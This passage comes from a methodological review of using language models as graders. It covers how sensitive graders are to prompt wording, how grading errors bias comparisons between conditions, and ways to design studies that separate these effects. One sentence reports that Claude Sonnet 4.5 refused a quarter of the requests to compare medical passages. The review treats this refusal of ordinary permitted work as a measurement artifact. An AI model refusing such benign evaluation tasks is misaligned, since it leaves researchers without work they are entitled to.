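To tell these apart, the researcher grades each item four times, twice with wording A and twice with wording B. The researcher averages repeat agreement over the two wordings. Agreement across wordings is the share of items on which an A run matches a B run. The effect of rewording is then

change = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

A change of −0.05 means that rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points.

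The result can mislead when a grader is noisy. Suppose two graders each judge 100 statements, and rewording the instructions reverses each grader's usual answer on 20 of them. One grader always gives its usual answer, while the other gives the opposite answer one time in five.

| | Consistent grader | Noisy grader |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 100% | 68% |
| Agreement across wordings | 80% | 60.8% |
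| Change | −20 points | −7.2 points |

The noisy grader gives its usual answer with probability 0.8. Two runs with the same wording match if both give the usual answer or both give the opposite one, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Where rewording reverses the usual answer, a run with wording A and a run with wording B match only if exactly one of them departs from the usual answer for its wording, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Rewording reverses the usual answer in 20% of cases, so agreement across wordings is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608.

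Rewording reverses the usual answer to 20 statements for both the noisy grader and the consistent one. A researcher who looked only at agreement across wordings would think that rewording changes 39% of the noisy grader's answers, about twice the figure for the consistent grader. After the subtraction, the noisy grader looks only about a third as sensitive as the consistent one.

The general formula shows why. If p_k and q_k are the probabilities that the grader chooses label k under the two wordings, the expected change for an item is

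change = −½ Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²

For the consistent grader, the probability of "yes" on a reversed item moves between 1 and 0. For the noisy one, it moves between 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 0.6, and squaring that gap reduces the effect to 0.36 of its full size. The formula also shows that the true change is below zero whenever wording has any effect. Proving that the change differs from zero is therefore of little use, and researchers need to ask whether it is large enough to matter.

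Bellibatlu and colleagues found a case in which noise hid a grader's sensitivity to wording. They sent prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's work. The harness submitted items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. With the harness, repeat agreement on ratings of summary coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The estimated change, which is the second measure minus the first, shrank from −0.206 to −0.124 even though the grader had become less consistent on both. The team therefore does not interpret any estimate with repeat agreement below 90%, which excluded 11 of their 98 combinations of grader and task.

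An earlier method reports the two kinds of agreement side by side. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, ran one prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts, then had paraphrasing software write increasingly distant versions of it. They scored both sets of answers with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. They advise researchers to investigate any score below 0.8. With GPT-3.5, most of the twelve classification tasks passed this mark when the prompt stayed the same. For several tasks, including labelling the tone of news articles, agreement dropped quickly even with mild paraphrases.

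Paraphrasing a prompt automatically stops researchers from choosing only the versions that make it look stable. But the more distant paraphrases are sometimes garbled, and a low score then shows only that garbled instructions produce bad data. The method needs no human labels, and about 3.1 million classifications cost $158. A 2% sample, costing about $3, showed the same basic trends for most datasets.

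### What JudgeSense found

JudgeSense contains 880 items from existing datasets, divided among four tasks. Each task has five prompt templates, and each item comes with two of them. When the task was to compare two texts, the grader was given them in both orders. All but one of the 25 graders ran at a temperature of 0. The table gives the average change across the graders with high enough repeat agreement.

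| Task | Items | Permitted answers | Change | Passes the 0.02 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Decide whether a statement is factual | 250 | Yes or no | −0.057 | Yes |
| Choose the better of two responses | 130 | A or B | −0.045 | No |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | −0.034 | No |

The measure does not reflect whether the answers are correct. The authors treat a change smaller than 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, and a task passes if its average change is larger than 0.02 after allowing for chance. They chose this threshold after seeing the first grader's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

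All four tasks would pass if the graders were independent. But Alibaba trained seven of the 25, and models from one company share training data and methods, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others. The team therefore clustered the graders by the company that trained them and calculated the uncertainty from the differences between these groups, which made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. The result for choosing between responses then narrowly failed, because the usual correction for running four tests doubles its p-value from 0.042 to about 0.083. (The paper's table lists 0.042 as already corrected, but it matches the uncorrected calculation.) For the two tasks that failed, the evidence neither establishes nor rules out an effect large enough to matter.

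Averages also hide large differences between graders. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded the answers in the patient-question study by Yun and colleagues, the change was −0.298 for coherence and −0.100 for factuality. Its repeat agreement on these tasks was 98.6% and 99.6%, so repeating the same prompt would have given almost no warning that rewording it mattered. Neither task is the same as reading an evidence direction, so these figures can't be applied directly to the patient-question study. But they show that this grader was sensitive to wording even at a temperature of 0.

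For the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the change for coherence was only −0.062, but the model's repeat agreement of 90.2% was barely high enough to interpret that change, so noise may be masking part of the effect. Larger models were not reliably more stable. For Qwen3, the change for relevance was −0.032 with 8 billion parameters, −0.004 with 14 billion and −0.036 with 32 billion. The benchmark includes no OpenAI models.

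### Why ratings from 1 to 5 change most

A five-point scale has four boundaries between neighbouring ratings, while a yes-or-no question has one. If a grader internally scored each summary on a continuous scale and rounded to the nearest rating, a new wording that raised the scores by 0.1 would move a summary at 3.45 from 3 to 4 and one at 4.45 from 4 to 5. With only two labels, "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the same shift would change only the first summary's label.

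Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this explanation by converting the ratings into those two labels after the graders had answered. The average change shrank from −0.181 to −0.074, so about 59% of the effect came from having five ratings instead of two. The remaining effect was still about 1.3 times the effect for factuality. A different dividing line between "high" and "low" would have given a different figure.

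Most of the changes were probably small. Median exact agreement between wordings was 76%, while median weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.82. One-point shifts may matter little in an average over hundreds of summaries if the increases and decreases cancel out. They matter more if the new wording raises most ratings, or if the researcher keeps only summaries rated 4 or above.

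A grader can go from almost certain of "yes" to barely favouring it without its recorded answer changing, so the small changes on the two-label tasks don't prove that the graders' judgements were stable. Coherence is also hard to judge. The best grader matched the human rating for 45% of summaries, while always answering "4" would have matched 35%.

### The withdrawn first version

The authors withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after review because faults in the test had produced some of its results. One factuality template asked whether a response contained errors and told the grader to answer "no" if the response was accurate. The other templates asked whether the text was correct, so the right answer for an accurate text was "yes". The scoring software recorded these two correct answers as a disagreement. The reversal produced nearly the same rate of apparent disagreement in every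 grader, which helped the authors trace it to the template.

The first version also placed the correct candidate first in every comparison of two texts, so a grader that always answered "A" would have scored 100% for accuracy and a perfect 1.000 for stability. Most graders did score 1.000 for stability on these comparisons. The new version presents each pair in both orders, so always answering "A" gives 50% accuracy.

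The rebuilt benchmark also had faults before its release. The software rotated the template pairs in step with alternating true and false statements, so the choice of templates revealed the answer. The team found this by calculating how well simple rules would score without using the meaning of the text. They also withdrew an earlier conclusion, based on three graders from one company, that the task matters more than the choice of grader.

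No independent person or model has checked that the two templates in each of the 40 pairs ask for the same judgement. Software confirmed that both templates permit the same answers and do not reverse their meaning, but software cannot establish whether "accurate" and "factually correct" set the same standard. Some of the measured change may therefore come from real differences in meaning.

### Repeated runs and item response theory

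Running each wording many times and comparing the most common answers keeps random variation from hiding the effect of wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used this approach with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model chose the better of two responses to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the grader's most common verdict for that question. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so some of this variation may come from their position. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the figures for the two models to 2.8% and 7.9%.

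The wording test was much smaller, covering ten questions with 20 runs per wording for each grader. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and grader, or 25%. Even if the combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%. The test also didn't compare two separate sets of 20 runs with the same wording. Two such sets would often have different most common verdicts when a grader is almost evenly split. The alternative prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the phrasing.

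The study is more useful for deciding how many times to repeat a prompt. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs in 86.6% of cases, and it took about 11 runs to reach 95%. Repetition removes random variation between runs but not the effect of the wording.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method from educational testing, where item response theory separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the "student" is a text with an unknown quality θ_j, and each wording p of the instructions has its own thresholds. The probability that text j receives a rating of at least k is

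P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk)))

where β_pk is the quality at which a text has an even chance of reaching rating k, and α_p is how sharply the ratings distinguish between texts. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for a rating of 4 is 0.5 under one wording and 0.8 under another. A text with a quality of 0.65 then has a 57% chance of a 4 or better under the first wording and 43% under the second.

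The researchers added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to grading prompts and tested seven models. From the fitted equation they calculated two measures:

- Prompt consistency compares how much quality varies among texts with the same rating under each wording. The score is the standard deviation of this variation across wordings divided by its mean, and the researchers accept scores up to 0.10.
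- Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts instead of uncertainty. They require at least 0.70.

No model met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries but not for coherence, where its prompt consistency score was 0.29. When models graded images, marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but prompt consistency scores ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. A grader can therefore rank items clearly under each wording and still be sensitive to changes in wording.

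The consistency score can miss a change in wording that shifts all ratings equally. If a new wording lowered every rating by one point, and no text already had the lowest rating, the same texts would still share a rating and the score would be a perfect 0. The method also lacks a comparison with repeated runs of the same prompt, so unlike JudgeSense, it cannot separate the effect of wording from noise.

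In the same study, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised marginal reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95 across three criteria for judging conversations. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further. A five-point scale thus records more about each text, even though rewording changes its ratings more often. Averaging ratings over several wordings would keep the extra detail and make the result depend less on any one wording.

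### Whether rigid answer matching explains the effect

Much of the evidence that wording matters comes from tests in which software checks a model's answers against an answer key. If a change in the prompt's wording leads a model to answer "the second option" instead of "B", and the software accepts only "B", the score falls even though the answer is still correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors explain much of the reported prompt sensitivity.

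Researchers gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method used only the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The other method used a language model to grade whether the written response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Switching to the grader also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

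On the mathematics questions, the traditional scoring could recognise equivalent expressions, and rankings were almost equally stable under both methods, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.965. Good rules can therefore work as well as a grader, which supports the claim that rigid matching caused the instability elsewhere.

The argument is convincing for average scores on such tests, but less so when a researcher uses each answer as a data point. If rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, the average stays the same although 20 answers have changed. Hua and colleagues had human annotators check the answers and found that all 12 templates gave equally correct answers for 73% of questions. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a harder test, that share was 48%.

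The experiment varied the prompts given to the models taking the test, but the team did not report rewording the grader's prompt. They replaced one grader with another on ARC-Challenge and got similar results. The grader's task was also relatively easy because it was given the correct answer, which a grader rating coherence would not have.

Rigid matching could also inflate the apparent effect of wording in JudgeSense, because its software counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. This happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared medical passages. It refused 25% of the requests, and 33% of its responses were unreadable under one wording and 12% under the other. JudgeSense does not treat that result as evidence about wording. For coherence, where the effect was largest, fewer than 1% of each grader's answers were unreadable, so rigid matching cannot account for that effect.

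### Whether people shift too

Human annotators may also answer differently when their instructions change. If so, some of a model's sensitivity to wording may come from vague concepts such as "offensive", and it would be unfair to demand more stability from a model than from a person. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested this by giving people and five open models the same changes in instructions. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to identify its emotion. Ten people labelled each text under each version of the instructions, and each model labelled it 100 times.

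The researchers measured how far each change in wording moved the distribution of labels from the one produced by the original instructions, where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. This doesn't show that people were more sensitive to wording, because their distributions were based on ten labels, which give a much rougher picture than the models' 100. In the offensiveness task, adding the word "or" to the list of labels produced a difference of 0.31 for people, and none of the other changes went above 0.35. Most of the human figure is probably noise, but the study didn't compare two groups of ten people given identical instructions, which would have shown how much.

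A statistical test gives better evidence that people do react to instructions, with significant shifts for 8 of the 18 changes. Some of these 8 altered the task itself, for example by offering a different set of labels, while others were closer to rewording, such as reversing the order of the labels in the offensiveness task. The paper concludes that people resist typing errors and changes in label order better than models do, but its own test found a significant effect for one change of each kind. The test also treats the labels as independent, although each person labelled about 20 texts, so one unusually lenient person could affect many labels.

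Human reference labels also depend on instructions, and a study that gives people one set of instructions and the model another may mistake the effect of this difference for model error. The team found that models and people generally agreed more closely when they received identical instructions. A model's sensitivity to wording is still a problem, though. Ten annotators will read an unclear instruction in different ways, which shows up as disagreement and partly averages out. A single model may apply one reading to every item, and high agreement between its repeat runs then makes the data look more certain than they are.

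### Whether detail matters more than phrasing

Another objection is that wording matters mainly when the instructions leave the model guessing, so researchers should explain the task properly instead of polishing phrases. Çelebi and Penczynski tested this in *Much Ado about Prompting* (PLOS One, 2026) with three codebooks, the detailed instructions that researchers write for human annotators. One covered whether a message contained a promise, and the other two covered how many steps of strategic reasoning a player's message showed. The full codebooks were between 1,000 and 1,500 words long, while the shortest prompts had one line per category.

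When GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 were given the codebooks as prompts, their labels matched the human labels 82% to 88% of the time. For promises, the choice of model explained most of the variation in accuracy. For strategic reasoning, a specialised concept that models are less likely to have learned in training, the prompt's level of detail mattered about as much as the choice of model. Changes in formatting, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT 5.4 and a marginal one on GPT 5.4-nano. The Qwen models were more sensitive to these changes, but the same change could raise accuracy in one case and lower it in another.

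This is strong evidence that a capable model with full instructions can keep nearly the same accuracy when the phrasing changes, but weaker evidence that individual labels stay the same, since newly correct labels can offset newly wrong ones. The study also used only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, making the reference labels more trustworthy but excluding the ambiguous messages, which rewording is most likely to affect.

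Choi and colleagues provide some independent support. When they gave graders more detailed instructions for judging how natural a conversation sounded, GPT-4o's prompt consistency score (lower is better) improved from 0.28 to 0.10, but Llama 4 Scout's worsened from 0.33 to 0.44. Çelebi and Penczynski likewise found that extra information could hurt smaller models.

Prompt length may largely explain the disagreement with JudgeSense. JudgeSense's coherence templates are one or two sentences long and explain only that 1 means incoherent and 5 means very coherent. The change of −0.181 is therefore a good reason to be careful with short rating prompts, but it may overstate the effect of wording on a grader with a full codebook. Researchers can check whether it does by running the four-call test on their own codebook and a random sample of their items, including the ambiguous ones.

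Detecting a small change requires a large sample. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 250 factuality items, the standard error of the change was about 0.013. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true change about 2.8 times its standard error, which is about 0.04 here. A test of this size takes 1,000 calls and could still easily miss a change of 0.02, the smallest that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful.

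## How grading errors distort a comparison between conditions

Researchers often look for differences of only a few percentage points between conditions. A grader's mistakes can shrink such a difference, hide it, or make one appear where none exists. The effect depends more on whether the grader makes mistakes equally often in both conditions than on how many it makes.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

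Suppose a grader labels each answer positive or negative, for example according to whether it says that a treatment works. Let p be the true rate, which is the share of answers that really are positive, and let T be the grader's true positive rate. Let F be its false positive rate, the share of real negatives that it wrongly labels positive (1 minus the true negative rate). The share of answers that the grader labels positive is then

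observed rate = pT + (1 − p)F

The first term covers the real positives that the grader finds, and the second covers its false alarms.

If T and F are the same in conditions 0 and 1, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed difference = (p₁ − p₀)(T − F)

For any imperfect grader, T − F is less than 1, so the measured difference shrinks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, which would turn a true difference of 10 percentage points into 6. A researcher might miss a real effect, but the direction would be right on average as long as T is larger than F.

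Now suppose that the true rate p is the same in both conditions but the grader's error rates are not. The result is

observed difference = p(T₁ − T₀) + (1 − p)(F₁ − F₀)

Grading errors can create a difference between conditions where none exists. Suppose half the answers are positive in both conditions, and the grader wrongly marks 10% of the negative answers in each as positive. It correctly identifies 90% of the positive answers to technical questions, but only 84% of those to plain-language questions. It therefore reports 50% positive answers in the technical condition and 47% in the plain-language condition, a false gap of 3 percentage points. Its accuracy is 90% in the technical condition and 87% in the plain-language condition, and few researchers would worry about either figure.

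The same errors can hide a real difference. If the true rate in the plain condition were 54%, the measured rate would be 0.54 × 0.84 + 0.46 × 0.10, or about 50%, and the conditions would look identical.

Collecting more data makes a false gap between conditions more likely to look statistically significant. With 1,000 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a false gap of 3 points could be mistaken for chance variation. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and the same gap looks highly significant.

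For rare outcomes, such as serious harms, a difference between conditions in the false-alarm rate F distorts the comparison more than an equal difference in T, so false alarms are the errors to check first. If only 10% of answers are positive, the formula gives a false gap of 0.6 points for a six-point difference in T, but 5.4 points for the same difference in F.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) traces this algebra to Irwin Bross's 1954 paper on misclassification. Epidemiologists use it when a diagnostic test works better in one group of patients than in another. It also applies to numerical scores. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores one group too high by δ/2 and the other too low by δ/2. Its average error is zero, yet it adds δ to the measured difference between the groups.

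### Accurate graders with opposite errors

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than a standard one. Three imaginary graders read the notes of 10,000 patients and recorded whether each patient's notes mentioned a reaction. The new drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, meaning that it multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 2.7. The accuracy figures and estimated effects in the table come from the paper, and the observed rates follow from its simulation equations.

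| Grader's errors | Accuracy | Observed rate, new drug | Observed rate, standard drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Reverses 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the standard one | 93.6% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the standard one | 93.8% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

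The least accurate grader gives the estimate closest to the true gap. Its error rates are the same in both groups, so the gap of 20 points shrinks by the factor T − F = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, to 14 points. The other two graders are almost equally accurate, but one makes the new drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose these error rates for illustration, and a ratio of 25 to 1 is extreme. The simulation shows that overall accuracy can't guarantee a sound comparison, but it doesn't show how often real graders distort comparisons in this way.

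Yang and Wang reanalysed two published studies, replacing the human labels with labels from eight language models. One study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US elementary schools, in which human graders scored the pupils' argumentative essays. With the human scores, the programme had an effect size of 0.44 for social studies essays. The effect was smaller with every model's scores, ranging from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, but it was always positive and significant.

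Some of this shrinkage would occur even without differential error. If the effect sizes are in standard deviations, as is usual, random noise in the scores makes the standard deviation larger and the effect smaller. When a model's errors are unrelated to the programme, the expected effect is roughly the human one multiplied by the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores. Gemma-3-27B had a correlation of 0.65, so noise alone would give about 0.29. Its estimate of 0.35 suggests that, compared with the human graders, it scored the essays of pupils in the programme slightly more generously. The model with the highest correlation (0.73), gpt-oss-120B, gave a lower estimate than Gemma, so agreement with human scores was a poor guide to which model would best reproduce the result.

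The other study concerned economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. Human coders had found that reports linked Russian officials with good news more often than with bad news, by about 24 percentage points. Some models, including gpt-oss-120B, also showed a positive difference. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it, so that officials seemed to be linked with bad news more often. Gemma had come closest to the human result in the literacy trial, which suggests that a model's performance on one task is a poor guide to its errors on another.

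Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments, so they were probably applying different ideas of what it means to attribute news to an official. The crowdsourced human labels may not settle which is right. Yang and Wang also infer unequal errors from the changed results, without reporting each model's error rates separately for the two groups being compared.

### Error rates measured in each condition

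Fiedler (2026) measured those rates in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered multiple-choice questions with a known answer key. A larger model, Mistral Large, then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The grading prompt was the same for both small models.

| Biology questions | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
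|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Grader's true positive rate | 74.6% | 98.8% | −24.2 points |
| Grader's false positive rate | 65.2% | 60.5% | +4.7 points |
| Accuracy according to the grader | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but the grader scored it well below the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the observed difference (−17.3 to −7.9) is far from the true difference. With the error rates entered, the formula predicts a gap of −15.6 points. This matches the observed difference only approximately because Fiedler estimated the error rates on a separate third of the questions.

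Part of the problem may be a mismatch between the grading prompt and the answer key. The grader had to judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the key recorded only whether the final answer was correct. If Gemma 3 often reached the right answer with incomplete reasoning, the grader could follow its instructions and still disagree with the key. A difference in how the models write would then look like a difference in their knowledge of biology.

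On law questions, the same grader put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6. But it scored the models at about 72% and 70% accuracy, when their true accuracy was 33% and 31%. T − F was only about 0.16 here, so equal error rates would have shrunk the lead to about 0.4 points. The grader's error rates happened to differ between the models by enough to make up the rest, which nobody could have known without the answer key.

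Crayton found a smaller distortion in a comparison between prompts, which is closer to the patient-question study. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and then received a follow-up message. Software that combined rules with a language model recorded whether each response made an unsupported claim. According to this software, a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. When another language model labelled the same 300 pairs of responses, the difference fell to 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Labels from a third model also gave a difference of 2.3 points.

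The software had looked reliable in a separate balanced sample of 288 responses, where it agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, but those extremes come from 1 error among 38 negatives and 7 among 21, and the rates did not differ significantly across the six prompts. The matched comparison is better evidence because it estimated the software's overstatement at 7.0 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 12.8. No human labelled any of the responses, however, so the study provides stronger evidence that the two instruments give different results for the comparison than it does about which one is right.

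### Grading errors in the patient-question study

Yun and colleagues compared how often pairs of answers had the same evidence direction, so the formula needs a small change. Suppose the grader labels an answer correctly with probability a, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong directions at random. This is equivalent to reading the answer properly with probability g and guessing among all four directions the rest of the time, where

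g = (4a − 1) / 3

Two labels reflect what the answers really say only if the grader reads both properly. Otherwise they match by luck a quarter of the time. If the grader's errors on the two answers are independent,

observed agreement = ¼ + (true agreement − ¼) × g₁g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the values of g for the two answers. With 95% accuracy on every answer, g₁g₂ is about 0.87. The observed framing effect of 4.2 points would then be a real effect of about 4.8, shrunk by the grader's noise.

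Error rates may differ between the two conditions, though, because answers to negative questions may be harder to grade. If there were no framing effect, a grader that was 95% accurate on answers to positive questions would have to be about 89% accurate on answers to negative ones to produce the whole 4.2-point difference. Accuracy could fall if negative questions draw more uncertain answers, which Claude mislabelled more often than other answers in the study by Mo and colleagues. At that study's error rates, the share of uncertain answers would have to be about 30 percentage points higher for negative questions to lower accuracy by six points, and a difference that large would itself be a framing effect. Grading errors could easily have changed the size of the measured difference, but they probably don't explain all of it.

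#### Different grading questions for technical and plain language

Another problem with the comparison of language styles is that the grading questions were worded differently, which the researchers name as a possible confound. If "amifostine" became "medicine" in the grading question as well, the grader had a vaguer task in the plain-language condition. The researchers don't estimate how much this could affect the comparison.

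The formula gives a rough answer. Each plain-language grading question applied to both the baseline pairs and the framed pairs, so a loss of accuracy would lower agreement in both and change the framing effect only by shrinking it. The table is calculated from the technical results for the two templates that had plain versions, assuming that the grader was 95% accurate in the technical condition and that language style had no real effect on agreement.

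| | Baseline agreement | Framed agreement | Framing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, observed | 76.1% | 71.5% | 4.6 |
| Plain, if the grader is 90% accurate | 69.1% | 65.1% | 4.0 |
| Plain, if the grader is 87% accurate | 65.1% | 61.5% | 3.6 |
| Plain, observed | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 |

A drop in accuracy from 95% to 87% would be enough to mimic the observed difference between the framing effects. But it would also have cut baseline agreement to about 65%, and the observed figure was 75.5%. The nearly equal baselines are good evidence against such a large drop.

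Shared errors are harder to rule out. If a plain grading question was so vague that the grader answered "uncertain" for every answer about a review, all pairs for that review would agree. If this happened for a fifth of the reviews, the framing effect would shrink by a fifth and baseline agreement would rise by about five points. Extra random errors could then return baseline agreement to its original level while shrinking the effect further. Together, these errors could hide a real interaction between framing and language style without changing baseline agreement.

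Errors limited to one type of answer would distort the comparison most. If the grader's accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points only on answers to negative plain-language questions, framed agreement would drop by about a point while the baseline stayed the same. That drop is as large as the difference between the observed effects of 4.6 and 3.6 points. Using human labels to detect this loss of accuracy would take more than 4,000 labelled answers in each condition, assuming separate random samples and an 80% chance of detecting it.

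However, the study's statistical uncertainty is at least as large. The confidence interval for the interaction extends about 1.8 points in either direction, so even with perfect grading, the study could not have distinguished an interaction of about one point from zero.

### What the baseline leaves in the framing effect

The baseline in the patient-question study repeats one positive question word for word, so the framing effect may include the effect that any rewording would have. It may also include a difference in repeat agreement between positive and negative questions, since the researchers measured repeat agreement only for the positive ones.

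The missing repeat agreement can greatly change the estimated effect of framing. Suppose a model answers "higher" 90% of the time when the question is positive and 80% of the time when it is negative, and otherwise answers "uncertain". Two answers to the positive question agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A positive and a negative answer agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. By the study's measure, framing lowers agreement by 8 points. But two answers to the negative question agree in only 68% of cases, so the average of the two repeat agreements is 75%. Measured against that average, as was done earlier for grader prompts, agreement falls by only 1 point.

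In this example the model's usual answer stays the same, and the negative question mainly makes the model less consistent. A patient might care about that too, but it is a different finding from the negative question reversing the conclusion. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need a second answer to each negative question, which is about 53,000 more answers, a third more than they already had.

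The change of wording is a better-known problem. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that researchers should compare any targeted change to a prompt with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. (Byron Wallace co-wrote both this paper and the patient-question study.) In one experiment, they reversed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was well within chance. Without the paraphrases, the result would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

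They also tested whether repeating the same prompt is a sufficient baseline. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about 100 patient cases, and the researchers altered each case in four ways, such as removing the patient's gender or adding expressions of uncertainty. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and alteration, the alteration changed the answers significantly more than repeating the same prompt did. In 12 of those 14, it changed them no more than a paraphrase did.

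That ratio probably exaggerates the problem. According to the paper, the two tests use different statistics and the paraphrase test is more demanding. With 100 cases, that test could also miss real effects, and a paraphrase that slightly alters a medical case makes it too strict. Even so, an effect that exceeds a same-prompt baseline, as the framing effect does, may be mostly a reaction to new wording.

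Other studies of framing have included paraphrases, with mixed results:

- *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested different ways of presenting two conflicting instructions of equal authority. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions of responses) to 1 (no overlap), changing the framing moved the responses by 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the model. Paraphrasing the connecting phrase moved them by 0.02 to 0.08.
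- *Framing Matters* (2026) found that narration coloured by values changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, while making the narrative more vivid had no effect beyond that of paraphrasing.
- *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The two descriptions produced more disagreement than repeated runs did, and the effect remained when conversational paraphrases replaced the original templates.

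Framing effects can therefore be real and much larger than the effect of rewording, but each kind of framing needs its own test.

In the patient-question study, Yang, Levy and colleagues found that paraphrases changed more answers when they replaced more of the text. For one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens to 14% when it altered 60%. If rewording alone explained the framing effect, the effect should be largest where the two versions differ most. Among the single questions, however, it was largest for "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", which differ by one word. This suggests that the effect comes at least partly from the change in meaning. The larger effect in conversations is harder to interpret because several messages change there.

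The researchers could also check the direction of the changes, which agreement rates don't show. If a positive question encourages a positive answer, answers to positive questions should favour the treatment more often, whereas there is no obvious reason for harmless rewording to push answers one way. The team already has the labels for this test, but someone would have to record whether "higher" is good or bad for the patient in each review. The approach can detect small effects. When Yang, Levy and colleagues reversed the gender in short biographies, a model's choice between "professor" and "nurse" changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, but its underlying scores shifted clearly in the expected direction.

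### Designs that separate the effects

A team repeating the patient-question study could remove most of these doubts before collecting any data. The simplest change is to grade every condition with the same prompt, so that the grader receives the same question about amifostine and dry mouth whether the patient asked about "amifostine" or "medicine".

Answers from both conditions should be graded with the same model at the same time, as well as with the same prompt. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, reports that providers changed graders without notice and that one grader became unavailable in the middle of the study. If a team grades all the technical answers in March and all the plain ones in April, the effect of a model update in between can look like a difference between the conditions. Grading all the answers together in random order spreads the effect of any update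 evenly across the conditions.

#### Crossing prompts with conditions

A single grading prompt might still suit one condition better than another. To find out, researchers can write several prompts and apply each one to every condition. The figures below are invented and show the share of answers that the grader labels favourable.

| | Grading prompt A | Grading prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 50% | 46% |
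| Plain-language questions | 50% | 46% |

If the team had used prompt A only for the technical answers and prompt B only for the plain ones, it would have reported a gap of 4 points between the conditions. Grading both sets of answers with both prompts shows that the gap came from the prompts. If the gap between conditions had instead been 4 points under one prompt and zero under the other, the result would have depended on the grading prompt, and the team would have needed human labels to choose between the two prompts.

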